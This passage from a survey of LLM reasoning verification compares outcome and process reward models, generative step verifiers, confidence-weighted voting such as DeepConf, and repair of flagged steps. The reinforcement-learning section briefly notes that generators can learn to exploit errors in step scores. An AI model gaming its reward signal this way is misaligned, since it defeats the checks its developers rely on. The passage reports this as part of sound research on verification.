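The ORM and the PRM did about equally well on both measures. The figures in the last column come from 200 problems per system, and the raters often disagreed. The ORM's figure is 0.6 per cent if an error counts only when both raters see it, and 8.3 per cent if one rater is enough. The difference of 0.9 points between the verifiers therefore means little.

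The ORM surprisingly reduced reasoning errors even though it was never trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps can lead to a good result more often in other fields. Because they had little human data, they started the PRM from the trained ORM, which probably made the two models more alike.

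The two generators differ much more in their reasoning than in their answers. In one solution, the generator trained on its own solutions with right answers reached the correct total of 12 in a calculation of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". When an ORM selected from this generator's solutions, 12.4 per cent of the selected solutions with right answers still contained a wrong step. The share fell to 5.5 per cent when the researchers trained the generator on solutions that an ORM scored highly, instead of on all those with the right answer.

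### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM clearly outperformed the ORM on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. They fine-tuned both verifiers from GPT-4 and trained the PRM on the human step labels of PRM800K. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the PRM reached 78.2 per cent accuracy, while the ORM reached 72.4 per cent, only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9 per cent right, the ORM 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent.

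The two verifiers had different training data, however. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose training set consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large PRM took the place of human labellers. Three groups of verifiers learned from identical solutions with different labels:

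- a label for each step up to the first error
- one label for the solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label for the solution, positive if the final answer was right

Step labels worked best at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and final-answer labels did worst. An ordinary ORM's disadvantage therefore comes partly from labels that count right answers reached by flawed reasoning as successes, and partly from not knowing where a solution failed. Lightman and colleagues point out that nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so labeling another whole solution as wrong adds little information.

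Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 2022 result of Uesato and colleagues to the number of step labels. In their experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which matches what Uesato and colleagues saw. The process reward model (PRM) outperformed the outcome-trained verifier only with more data. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so their comparison shows that step labels helped the verifier choose right answers. It doesn't show whether the chosen solutions had fewer wrong steps.

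### Four verifiers in 14 domains

Most evidence for process reward models came from mathematics, and few studies gave the competing verifiers the same base model. Lee and colleagues (October 2025, later revised) used one protocol to train scoring and text-generating versions of both process and outcome reward models.

In mathematics, the verifiers were trained on PRM800K and used to choose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to GSM8K and MATH problems. Among the verifiers that output scores, the PRM beat the ORM, and the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM did worse than majority voting. The verifiers that write out their judgments did better than both, and among these the ORM was slightly ahead of the PRM.

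The other main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, history, health and engineering. The training set had about 84,000 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives percentage accuracy over all domains when 14-billion-parameter verifiers choose among 16 solutions from each of five generators.

| Generator | Majority voting | Scoring ORM | Scoring PRM | Writing ORM | Writing PRM |
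|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The writing ORM beats the next best verifier by two to five points with every generator, and Lee and colleagues found no domain in which it did notably worse than the others. The scoring ORM and PRM are practically tied. The writing PRM is last with three generators but beats both scoring verifiers with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, so Lee and colleagues go too far in describing it as uncompetitive.

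The writing ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both writing verifiers clearly beat the scoring ones. But the writing verifiers were much slower on one set of MMLU-Pro solutions, where the ORM took 0.057 seconds per solution and the PRM 0.031, compared with 0.0005 for each scoring verifier.

### Right answers after a wrong step

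Lee and colleagues offer several explanations for the PRMs' weaker results outside mathematics. One is that a PRM penalises chains that recover from a mistake, because the minimum step score stays low after a repair and the writing PRM stops checking at the first error.

The test used the ProcessBench solutions that have at least one wrong step but a right final answer, which make up 15.3 per cent of the benchmark. Both ORMs accepted these solutions more often than the PRMs did. With a larger base model, the ORMs accepted more of them and the PRMs accepted fewer.

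The paper calls these chains "aha" moments, but many may contain no recovery. ProcessBench records only the first error, so it can't distinguish a chain that corrects itself from one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. If a PRM flags the flawed reasoning, it has found a real error, but the test counts this as a mistake. Every solution in the test also has a right answer, so a verifier that approved everything would get a perfect score.

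Lee and colleagues tested whether the ORMs were only recognising correct answers by replacing all steps before the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, especially with the larger base model, so the scores do depend on the reasoning. But the ORMs could still have missed both the original error and its repair.

In the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues labelled a solution right only if all its steps were right, rather than judging it by its final answer. The ORMs therefore never learned to accept a repaired mistake, which makes their lead over the PRMs harder to explain. The difference probably lies in how the PRMs score a whole solution. Yang and colleagues' PRM learned from labelled repairs, but it still has to combine its step scores.

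The share of chains that reach a right answer through invalid reasoning also varies with the problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that such chains were extremely rare for all the models tested. They are common on the much harder problems that ProcessBench includes, so the figure of 15.3 per cent is specific to that mix of problems and generators.

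### Does the error of a PRM grow with length?

Another explanation is that a PRM has more chances to misjudge a step in a longer chain. Lee and colleagues support it with theorems. Let uₜ be the probability that step t is right, given that all earlier steps are. The theorems assume that a right last step implies that every earlier step is right, so the probability f that a solution with T steps is right is

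f = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T

They also assume that the PRM multiplies its own estimates ûₜ to get its estimate f̂. The errors then add up on a logarithmic scale:

log f̂ − log f = Σ δₜ, where δₜ = log ûₜ − log uₜ

Each δₜ has an average part and a random part. The theorem for the scoring PRM makes three assumptions about the random parts:

- Their variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ².
- Steps more than k apart have uncorrelated errors, and the covariance of closer steps is never below −ρ.
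- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so errors at nearby steps cannot cancel out completely.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared error grows at least linearly with the number of steps:

E[(log f̂ − log f)²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

For example, with σ² = 0.04, k = 2 and ρ = 0.005, the bound is 0.2 for 10 steps and 2 for 100. For a writing PRM, the theorem assumes extra variance τ² per step because the written checks vary, which raises the bound to (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. Another theorem covers the average of several checks. It needs an additional condition on their variance, and its bound is useful only if the verifier's average error is small.

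For an ORM, the corresponding result is

E[(log f̂ − log f)²] ≤ τ²_ORM + β²_ORM

Here τ²_ORM is a limit on the variance of the ORM's error, and β²_ORM is the average squared bias. Lee and colleagues conclude that an ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on chain length, but this largely follows from the theorem's assumption that τ²_ORM is the same for every length. Nothing prevents the bias from growing with chain length.

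An ORM that gives every solution a score of 0.5 meets the assumption because its error has no variance. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, a 10-step solution is correct with probability 0.60, and the squared error in log probability is 0.03. A 100-step solution is correct with probability 0.006, and the squared error is almost 20. The inequality still holds, but only because the bias term has grown.

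The theorems also describe different verifiers from those used in the experiments, where the scoring PRM takes the minimum of its step scores and the writing PRM uses the probability of its final "Yes". Errors do not add up in the same way under the minimum, because the logarithm of the lowest score differs from the logarithm of the true minimum by at most the largest single error. A long chain can still trigger a false alarm, as the earlier arithmetic on flags showed, but the linear bound does not describe this. When Lee and colleagues compared combining rules on MMLU-Pro, the minimum and the product gave accuracies within half a point of each other for every generator, so accumulating errors in the product cannot be the main cause of the PRMs' results. The theorems also assume that a right last step means all steps are right, which excludes the self-correcting chains of the other explanation.

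The measurements partly support this. When Lee and colleagues grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by their number of steps, from one or two up to 162, both PRMs lost more accuracy in judging long solutions than the ORMs did. They also correlated each domain's average number of steps with the verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the writing PRM, close to zero (−0.06) for the scoring PRM, 0.32 for the scoring ORM and 0.40 for the writing ORM.

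### Noisy labels and missing long chains

Step labels outside mathematics usually come from another model and contain mistakes. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. The scoring PRM's accuracy fell sharply as the noise increased, while the writing PRM's accuracy was much less affected.

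The scoring PRM's sensitivity may come partly from its training loss, which ignores every step after the first one labelled wrong. If each label in a correct 10-step solution has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, 65 per cent of such solutions will have at least one correct step labelled wrong. Each of these solutions trains the PRM to reject a correct step, and the loss ignores the labels after it. An ORM trained on multiple-choice questions avoids this problem because its labels come from the answer key.

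Better step labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the scoring PRM's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 65.6 to 66.6 per cent with the Llama-3.1-8B solutions, which is about a point above the scoring ORM. Label noise therefore explains some of the difference between mathematics and the other domains. It does not explain the writing PRM's results, since that verifier was robust to the noise in mathematics.

Lee and colleagues blame the filtering of the writing PRM's training data. A written check is kept only if all its step verdicts match the labels, which is less likely for long solutions. If the checking model has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing with each label, a check of 5 steps is kept with probability 0.59 and one of 20 steps with probability 0.12. On MMLU-Pro, the filter kept 28 per cent of the PRM's checks and 51 per cent of the ORM's. In engineering, it kept only 13.5 per cent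 of the PRM's.

The PRM therefore learned mostly from short solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch between training and test solution lengths with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which lengths would have to change to turn the training distribution into the test distribution. The distance was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 for the ORM's training set and 3.1 for the PRM's. The writing PRM also tended to gain less over majority voting in domains with a larger mismatch (correlation −0.63).

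An attempt to fix the mismatch casts doubt on this explanation. With a looser filter, 45.5 per cent of the PRM's checks survived and the distance fell from 3.1 to 2.0. Accuracy with the Llama-3.1-8B solutions rose only from 64.3 to 64.8 per cent, compared with 70.0 for the writing ORM. Either the remaining mismatch causes most of the PRM's shortfall, or the lack of long solutions is not the main problem. Engineering has by far the largest mismatch, at 12.7 steps, so the correlation across 14 domains may also depend heavily on one difficult subject.

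### Step verifiers that reason before judging

Lee and colleagues trained their writing verifiers to imitate another model's checks, without reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning in August 2025 to train judges that analyse each step before giving a verdict. Their best 7B judge reached an average first-error F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a scoring PRM trained on the same labels.

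The written analysis contributed much of the gain. In a version with slightly different labels, the 7B judge scored 60.5 with the analysis and 47.9 without it. A 1.5B judge scored 36.2 with it and 34.3 without it, so a small model seems to benefit less from reasoning about a step. Xiong and colleagues also argue that step labels are essential, because RL-TANGO, a comparable 7B judge that learned only from outcomes, scored 43.9.

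A newer result contradicts that claim. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) presents TIPS, a method that trains a step verifier without step labels. The verifier reads a complete solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and then labels the whole solution right or wrong. It earns a reward of 1 if this final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. The table gives the average first-error F1 on ProcessBench.

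| Verifier | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN | rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |

TIPS used only 3,200 labelled solutions, and its 4B verifier located first errors better than every other trained verifier in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. Here too, the gain depended on writing out the reasoning. Training raised the Instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points when it reasoned before outputting its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output them directly.

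Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the verifier's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the steps. It must be large if the outcome is hard to judge without written reasoning, the verifier's error rate Pₑ is low, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a coin flip before any reasoning is written (1 bit), the final verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits), and 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain once the step labels are known. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0.14 = 0.39 bits. Because the outcome is binary, the bound cannot exceed one bit, whereas identifying the first error among eight equally likely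 steps takes three bits. The theorem makes it plausible that outcome training teaches a verifier something about steps, but the evidence that it teaches the verifier to locate errors comes from the experiments.

The method can also fail. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome judgements kept improving while the F1 for locating errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that a weaker model learns to tell that a solution is wrong without working out why. RL-TANGO also starts from a Qwen2.5-7B model, which may explain why outcome training performed so poorly in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. On agent tasks, where a failure often has no clearly wrong step, TIPS raised scores for locating the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

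Getting better at locating errors hardly helped a verifier choose correct answers. TIPS raised the prompted Thinking model's F1 for locating errors by almost 25 points, but its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent. On the same task, majority voting got 67.8 per cent right and the SCAN verifier 69.2. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1 per cent.

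These results don't settle what happens on very long chains, because ProcessBench solutions are short. Xiong and colleagues left out models that think at length, whose chains often have more than 150 steps when split at blank lines, because labelling them would have cost too much.

### Reasoning checks as training rewards

Verifiers can also supply rewards for training a generator. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs often select solutions better than ORMs when reliable step labels exist, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. A generator can learn to exploit errors in the step scores, and rewarding only outcomes sometimes works better.

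Two 2026 studies did get better results by rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer, though neither used a PRM's learned scores to check the reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge whether the reasoning was valid. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent and that of the 14B model from 43.2 to 47.1. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared an agent's intermediate evidence on HotpotQA with annotated facts. The agent scored 57.7 when only the answer was rewarded and 61.4 when the evidence was rewarded too.

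Reading the reasoning helps with some tasks but not others. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared judges that saw only the final answer with judges that saw the whole chain; neither scored individual steps. Seeing the chain improved judgements in mathematics and coding but made them much worse on instruction following, where the reasoning can contain a correct plan that the model then fails to carry out.

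## Choosing among many sampled chains

A system that samples many chains for one question can choose among them without a trained verifier by using token probabilities the model already computes. DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), scores each chain by the model's confidence in its least confident stretch or at its end. It then gives low-scoring chains less weight in the vote on the final answer, or excludes them. DeepConf can raise final accuracy without identifying which step is wrong, because it only has to separate good chains from bad ones.

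### Confidence over a whole chain and over part of it

DeepConf uses the k most likely tokens at each position, usually 20. If pⱼ(v) is the probability of token v at position j, the token confidence is

Cⱼ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ(v), over the k most likely tokens

This is a version of self-certainty that uses only the k most likely tokens, so a high value again means that the model is confident. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, from the false subtraction in the pens chain, give 1.97.

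Fu and colleagues turn these values into a score for a chain of N tokens in several ways:

- Average confidence: C_avg = (1/N) Σ Cⱼ, over the whole chain
- Window confidence: Wⱼ = (1/w) Σ Cᵢ, over the w tokens ending at position j
- Bottom-10% confidence: the mean of the lowest tenth of the values Wⱼ
- Lowest-window confidence: min Wⱼ
- Tail confidence: the mean of Cⱼ over the last 2,048 tokens

The windows overlap, and in most of the experiments they are 2,048 tokens long. The total weight of an answer a is the sum of the scores of the chains that give it:

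V(a) = Σ C(chain), over chains that answer a

A method can discard low-scoring chains before the vote. One setting keeps only the highest-scoring 10 per cent of chains, and a more conservative one keeps the top 90 per cent.

Suppose a model writes nine chains for the pens problem. Five make the false subtraction and answer 13, and four answer 11. The chains answering 13 have an average confidence of 16, but their lowest window has a confidence of 12 because each chain has a passage where confidence drops. The chains answering 11 have an average confidence of 17 and a lowest window of 16.

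| Voting method | Weight for 13 | Weight for 11 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Weighted by average confidence | 5 × 16 = 80 | 4 × 17 = 68 | 13 |
| Weighted by lowest window | 5 × 12 = 60 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 11 |
| Top four chains by average confidence | 0 | 4 × 17 = 68 | 11 |

Weighting changes the winner only if the ratio between the confidences is larger than the ratio between the votes. Here the confidence ratio is 16/12, or 1.33, and the vote ratio is 5/4, or 1.25, so weighting by the lowest window is just enough to change the winner. With filtering, a small but consistent difference in average confidence is enough to remove every chain that answers 13, and it would remove them even if 13 were right.

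### Local measurement and filtering

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on five open models with problems from four mathematics competitions. They also tested three of the models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They generated 4,096 chains per problem, drew 512 of them for each vote, and repeated the vote 64 times.

Their main table compares filtered local measures with an unfiltered average, so any gain could come from measuring locally or from discarding chains. An appendix gives the filtered average. The table below shows percentage accuracy on HMMT25, the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

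| Confidence measure | Chains kept | DeepSeek-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | All | 69.6 | 92.9 |
| Average | All | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Bottom 10% | Top 90% | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Tail | Top 90% | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Average | Top 10% | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Bottom 10% | Top 10% | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Tail | Top 10% | 83.9 | 88.9 |

For DeepSeek-8B, filtering accounts for the whole gain. With the same filter, the plain average does slightly better than tail confidence and almost five points better than bottom-10% confidence. For GPT-OSS-120B, every strict filter lowers accuracy, but filtering by the local measures lowers it much less than filtering by the average. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. HMMT25 has 30 problems, so the largest gain and the largest loss each come to about four problems. Repeating the vote 64 times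 reduces sampling noise but doesn't add problems.

The same pattern holds across all 23 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the average accuracy, which is 83.0 per cent for majority voting.

| Confidence measure | All chains | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Bottom 10% | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Lowest window | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
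| First tenth of the chain | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Weighting alone changes almost nothing. Filtering by average confidence adds 0.9 points, and using a local measure instead adds at most another 0.6. Much of that further gain comes from one combination of model and benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25. Without it, the filtered average matches the lowest window at 84.1 per cent and is about 0.1 points below tail confidence. The filtered average beats filtered bottom-10% confidence in 12 of the 23 combinations and loses in 8.

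Accuracy falls as the window shrinks. With the top 10 per cent of chains kept, the lowest window gives 84.4 per cent accuracy at 2,048 tokens, 84.0 at 1,024 and 83.5 at 512. Smaller windows should help if accuracy depended mainly on finding a short breakdown in the reasoning. Longer windows may do better because they average out more of the harmless uncertainty about wording.

### Does tail confidence locate anything?

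Tail confidence is local only in that it leaves out most of the chain. It always covers the end of the chain, so it can't indicate where an error is. In this respect, it is closer to the last-step scores in earlier sections than to a search for the faulty step. In a chain shorter than 2,048 tokens, it equals the average confidence over the whole chain.

The position of the lowest-confidence window varies from chain to chain, but at 2,048 tokens the window is too long to pinpoint an error. Fu and colleagues grade only final answers, so their results do not show whether the window contains the first error, or any error.

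*TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents a method for ending a chain once it contains the answer, finds that confidence peaks when the answer first appears and drops immediately afterwards, often at words such as "wait" or "but". A drop can therefore mark the start of a correction, so a strict confidence filter could discard a chain for correcting itself.

### Stopping a chain before it ends

Scoring a chain by its lowest-confidence window lets the system stop failing chains early, whether or not that window locates an error. The minimum can't rise as the chain grows. If the threshold is 15 and one window scores 13, the chain's final score can't exceed 13, so the system can stop generating it. An average could still rise above the threshold, and tail confidence is unknown until the chain ends.

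For each question, DeepConf first completes 16 chains and records the lowest window in each. The strict version sets the threshold s at the level that only the top 10 per cent of these chains reach, and the lenient version at the level that the top 90 per cent reach. The system then stops each new chain as soon as

Wⱼ < s

and gives it no vote. A further rule ends sampling altogether when the leading answer holds at least 95 per cent of the total vote weight, or when the number of chains reaches 512.

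The table compares the strict version with majority voting over 512 complete chains.

| Model and test | Majority voting | Strict early stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

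Across the 23 combinations, the strict version saves 44 to 85 per cent of the tokens. It is more accurate than majority voting in 15 combinations and less accurate in 7, with the largest drop, 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The lenient version saves 17 to 59 per cent of the tokens, and its accuracy is never more than a point below that of majority voting.

Much of the saving comes from the 95 per cent rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak chains saves 30 per cent of the tokens, and adding the rule raises this to 67 per cent. For DeepSeek-8B on the same test, the figures are 57 and 78 per cent. A system could apply a similar rule to unweighted votes. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested such a method with GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science questions. It needed 29 per cent of the tokens that ordinary majority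 voting used to come close to its best accuracy.

Later methods save tokens in other ways. *ParaTempo* (2026) ends generation once one answer has enough confidence-weighted votes. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) writes one chain first, then samples alternatives from a chosen point in it. This matches the accuracy of separate chains with 7 to 30 per cent fewer tokens.

### Ranking chains for the same question

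A vote compares only chains that answer the same question. An AUROC that pools chains from many questions can be high simply because easy questions get higher confidence, and that difference between questions doesn't help the vote. Iwase and colleagues therefore computed AUROC within each question and averaged the results, for five models on four sets of competition problems.

Bottom-10% confidence ranked chains better than average confidence in only 4 of the 20 combinations, while tail confidence did so in 18. For GPT-OSS-120B on the February 2026 HMMT, the AUROCs were 0.64 for bottom-10% confidence, 0.66 for average confidence and 0.73 for tail confidence. For Ministral3-14B, all three measures had AUROCs below 0.5 on every test, a reversal that token signals can also show for single steps. Overall, these results favour measuring confidence at the end of the chain over measuring it in the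 chain's least confident part.

Iwase and colleagues propose a different weight. They cut each chain after 75 per cent of its tokens, have the model write the rest again, and give more weight to an answer that appears both times. This resembles the rollouts that researchers use for labelling steps, but it needs no reference answer. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, right answers reappeared 66 per cent of the time and wrong ones 22 per cent. If r_C and r_W are these two rates and a question has only two possible answers, the weighted vote finds the right one, given enough chains, whenever the share of right chains exceeds

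r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With values of 0.66 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.25, whereas majority voting needs more than 0.50. The new weight had the highest within-question AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. It works poorly when a model repeats its mistakes as consistently as its right answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, use the rise in confidence along a chain. They add a multiple β of this rise to the average:

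score = C_avg + β · (confidence in the last tenth − confidence in the first tenth)

An answer's total is the mean score of its chains multiplied by the square root of their number, which reduces the influence of the vote count. With 512 chains, this method averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy across four models and four competitions, compared with 69.2 for majority voting, 69.8 for average confidence and 72.9 for filtered tail confidence. The paper is inconsistent about whether the average confidence method used a filter. It probably did not, since DeepSeek-8B scored 70.0 per cent on HMMT25 with both that method and majority voting.

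Accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent when Wang and colleagues replaced the rise in confidence with the confidence in the last tenth alone. They conclude that the change along the chain matters, but removing the subtraction also makes the weights more alike. Suppose two chains both have an average confidence of 16 and a first tenth of 15, but their last tenths are 17 and 16. If β is 10, they score 36 and 26 with the subtraction (a ratio of 1.38) and 186 and 176 without it (a ratio of 1.06). Part of the gain from the subtraction may therefore come from larger differences between the weights.

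### Smaller votes

Keeping the top 10 per cent of 512 chains leaves about 51 votes, but the same filter on 128 chains leaves 13. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) tested votes of this size with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Their own scorer, NeuralConf, is a small neural network whose only input is the last 2,048 token confidences. They trained it on final-answer labels from 600 questions per dataset. The table gives accuracy on 300 other questions, with MMLU limited to science, mathematics and computing.

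| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Bottom 10%, top 10% of chains | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Tail, top 10% of chains | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Tail, top 90% of chains | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf beats majority voting by about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and by less than one on MATH, too few to establish an improvement. The losses from strict filtering on MMLU are much larger, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to the small number of remaining chains. A vote among 13 randomly chosen chains would show how much of the loss comes from having so few chains and how much from confidently wrong ones.

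NeuralConf separated right chains from wrong ones more clearly than tail confidence did, but the votes hardly changed. Short windows near the end of the chain were generally more informative than earlier ones. With the 1.5B model, both scorers were only modestly better than chance on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with tempting wrong options.

Keeping the top 10 per cent of eight chains leaves only one, so there is no vote. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested this case with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, using windows of 64 tokens. Majority voting reached 31.6 per cent accuracy. Weighting all eight chains by average confidence raised this to 33.0 per cent, and weighting by bottom-10% confidence raised it to 33.4. Keeping only the top chain by these measures lowered it to 26.2 and 26.6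 per cent respectively. Sampling less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, raised plain majority voting to 41.3 per cent, a far larger gain than confidence weighting produced.

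## Repairing a chain from a flagged step

Suppose a scorer flags step 3 of the pens chain. The system can respond in several ways, and the harm from a false flag depends on the response.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a revision | The model reads the chain with step 3 marked and writes a new solution | A complete rewrite, which may turn a right answer into a wrong one |
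| Go back and resample | The system keeps steps 1 and 2, and the model writes the rest again | A rewrite of everything after step 2, with the same risk |
| Spend more computation there | The model checks the step again or writes several versions of it | Mainly extra tokens |
| Use a stronger model | A more capable model takes over | A more expensive call |
| Decline to answer | The user gets no answer | The loss of a right answer, if the chain had one |

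### Finding an error and correcting it

By 2023, several attempts to make models correct their own reasoning had lowered accuracy, because the models often changed right answers to wrong ones. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested whether the models failed at finding errors or at correcting them. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 chains by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Each chain has a label for its first error. Human annotators labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly.

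Models found these errors much less reliably. GPT-4 did best, correctly locating the error or reporting that there was none in 52.9 per cent of chains when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. It scored 39.8 per cent when it read the whole chain and named a step, and 43.4 per cent when it wrote out a check of every step. Across models, the more text a method generated, the more often it reported errors in error-free chains.

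To test correction separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. The model went back to that step, replaced it with a different version and finished the chain. In a control condition, it went back to a random step instead. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right (g) and the share of right answers that became wrong (l). Accuracy rises only when the model's original accuracy is below g / (g + l), the break-even accuracy.

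| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Break-even accuracy | Break-even accuracy, random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 43% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 24% |

Knowing where the mistake was roughly doubled or tripled the share of wrong answers fixed. Even when every location is correct, though, backtracking can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task, backtracking would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 per cent if it started at 50, but lower it to 92.8 per cent if it started at 99.

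The losses are also uncertain, since most tasks had only 45 chains with a right answer. The third column leaves out an important source of loss, false flags on chains without an error, because the method never changes those chains when it is given the true error locations.

In simulations with imperfect locators, the gains exceeded the losses for most tasks once the locator was right in about 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A small classifier trained on the other four tasks was right in only 6 to 38 per cent.

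### Whether newer models can find their own errors

Large general-purpose models still showed the gap in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o had difficulty locating the first error in a mathematics solution, even when given the reference solution. A corrected version of the faulty solution helped much more, probably because its steps line up with those of the original.

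In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions, and found a large difference between them. Each model wrote its solution one thought at a time, was told that its answer was wrong, named the first faulty step and continued from the step before it. Three Claude models supplied the reference locations for the errors, and all three agreed in 68 per cent of cases.

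The success of a repair depends on whether the prefix, the part of the chain that the model keeps, still contains the error. Qwen2.5-7B flagged a step after the first error in 66 per cent of cases, which leaves the error in the prefix, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 8 per cent. New attempts from a prefix without the error succeeded 2.7 times as often as those from a prefix with it. Part of this difference may arise because models are better at both finding the error and reaching the solution on easier problems.

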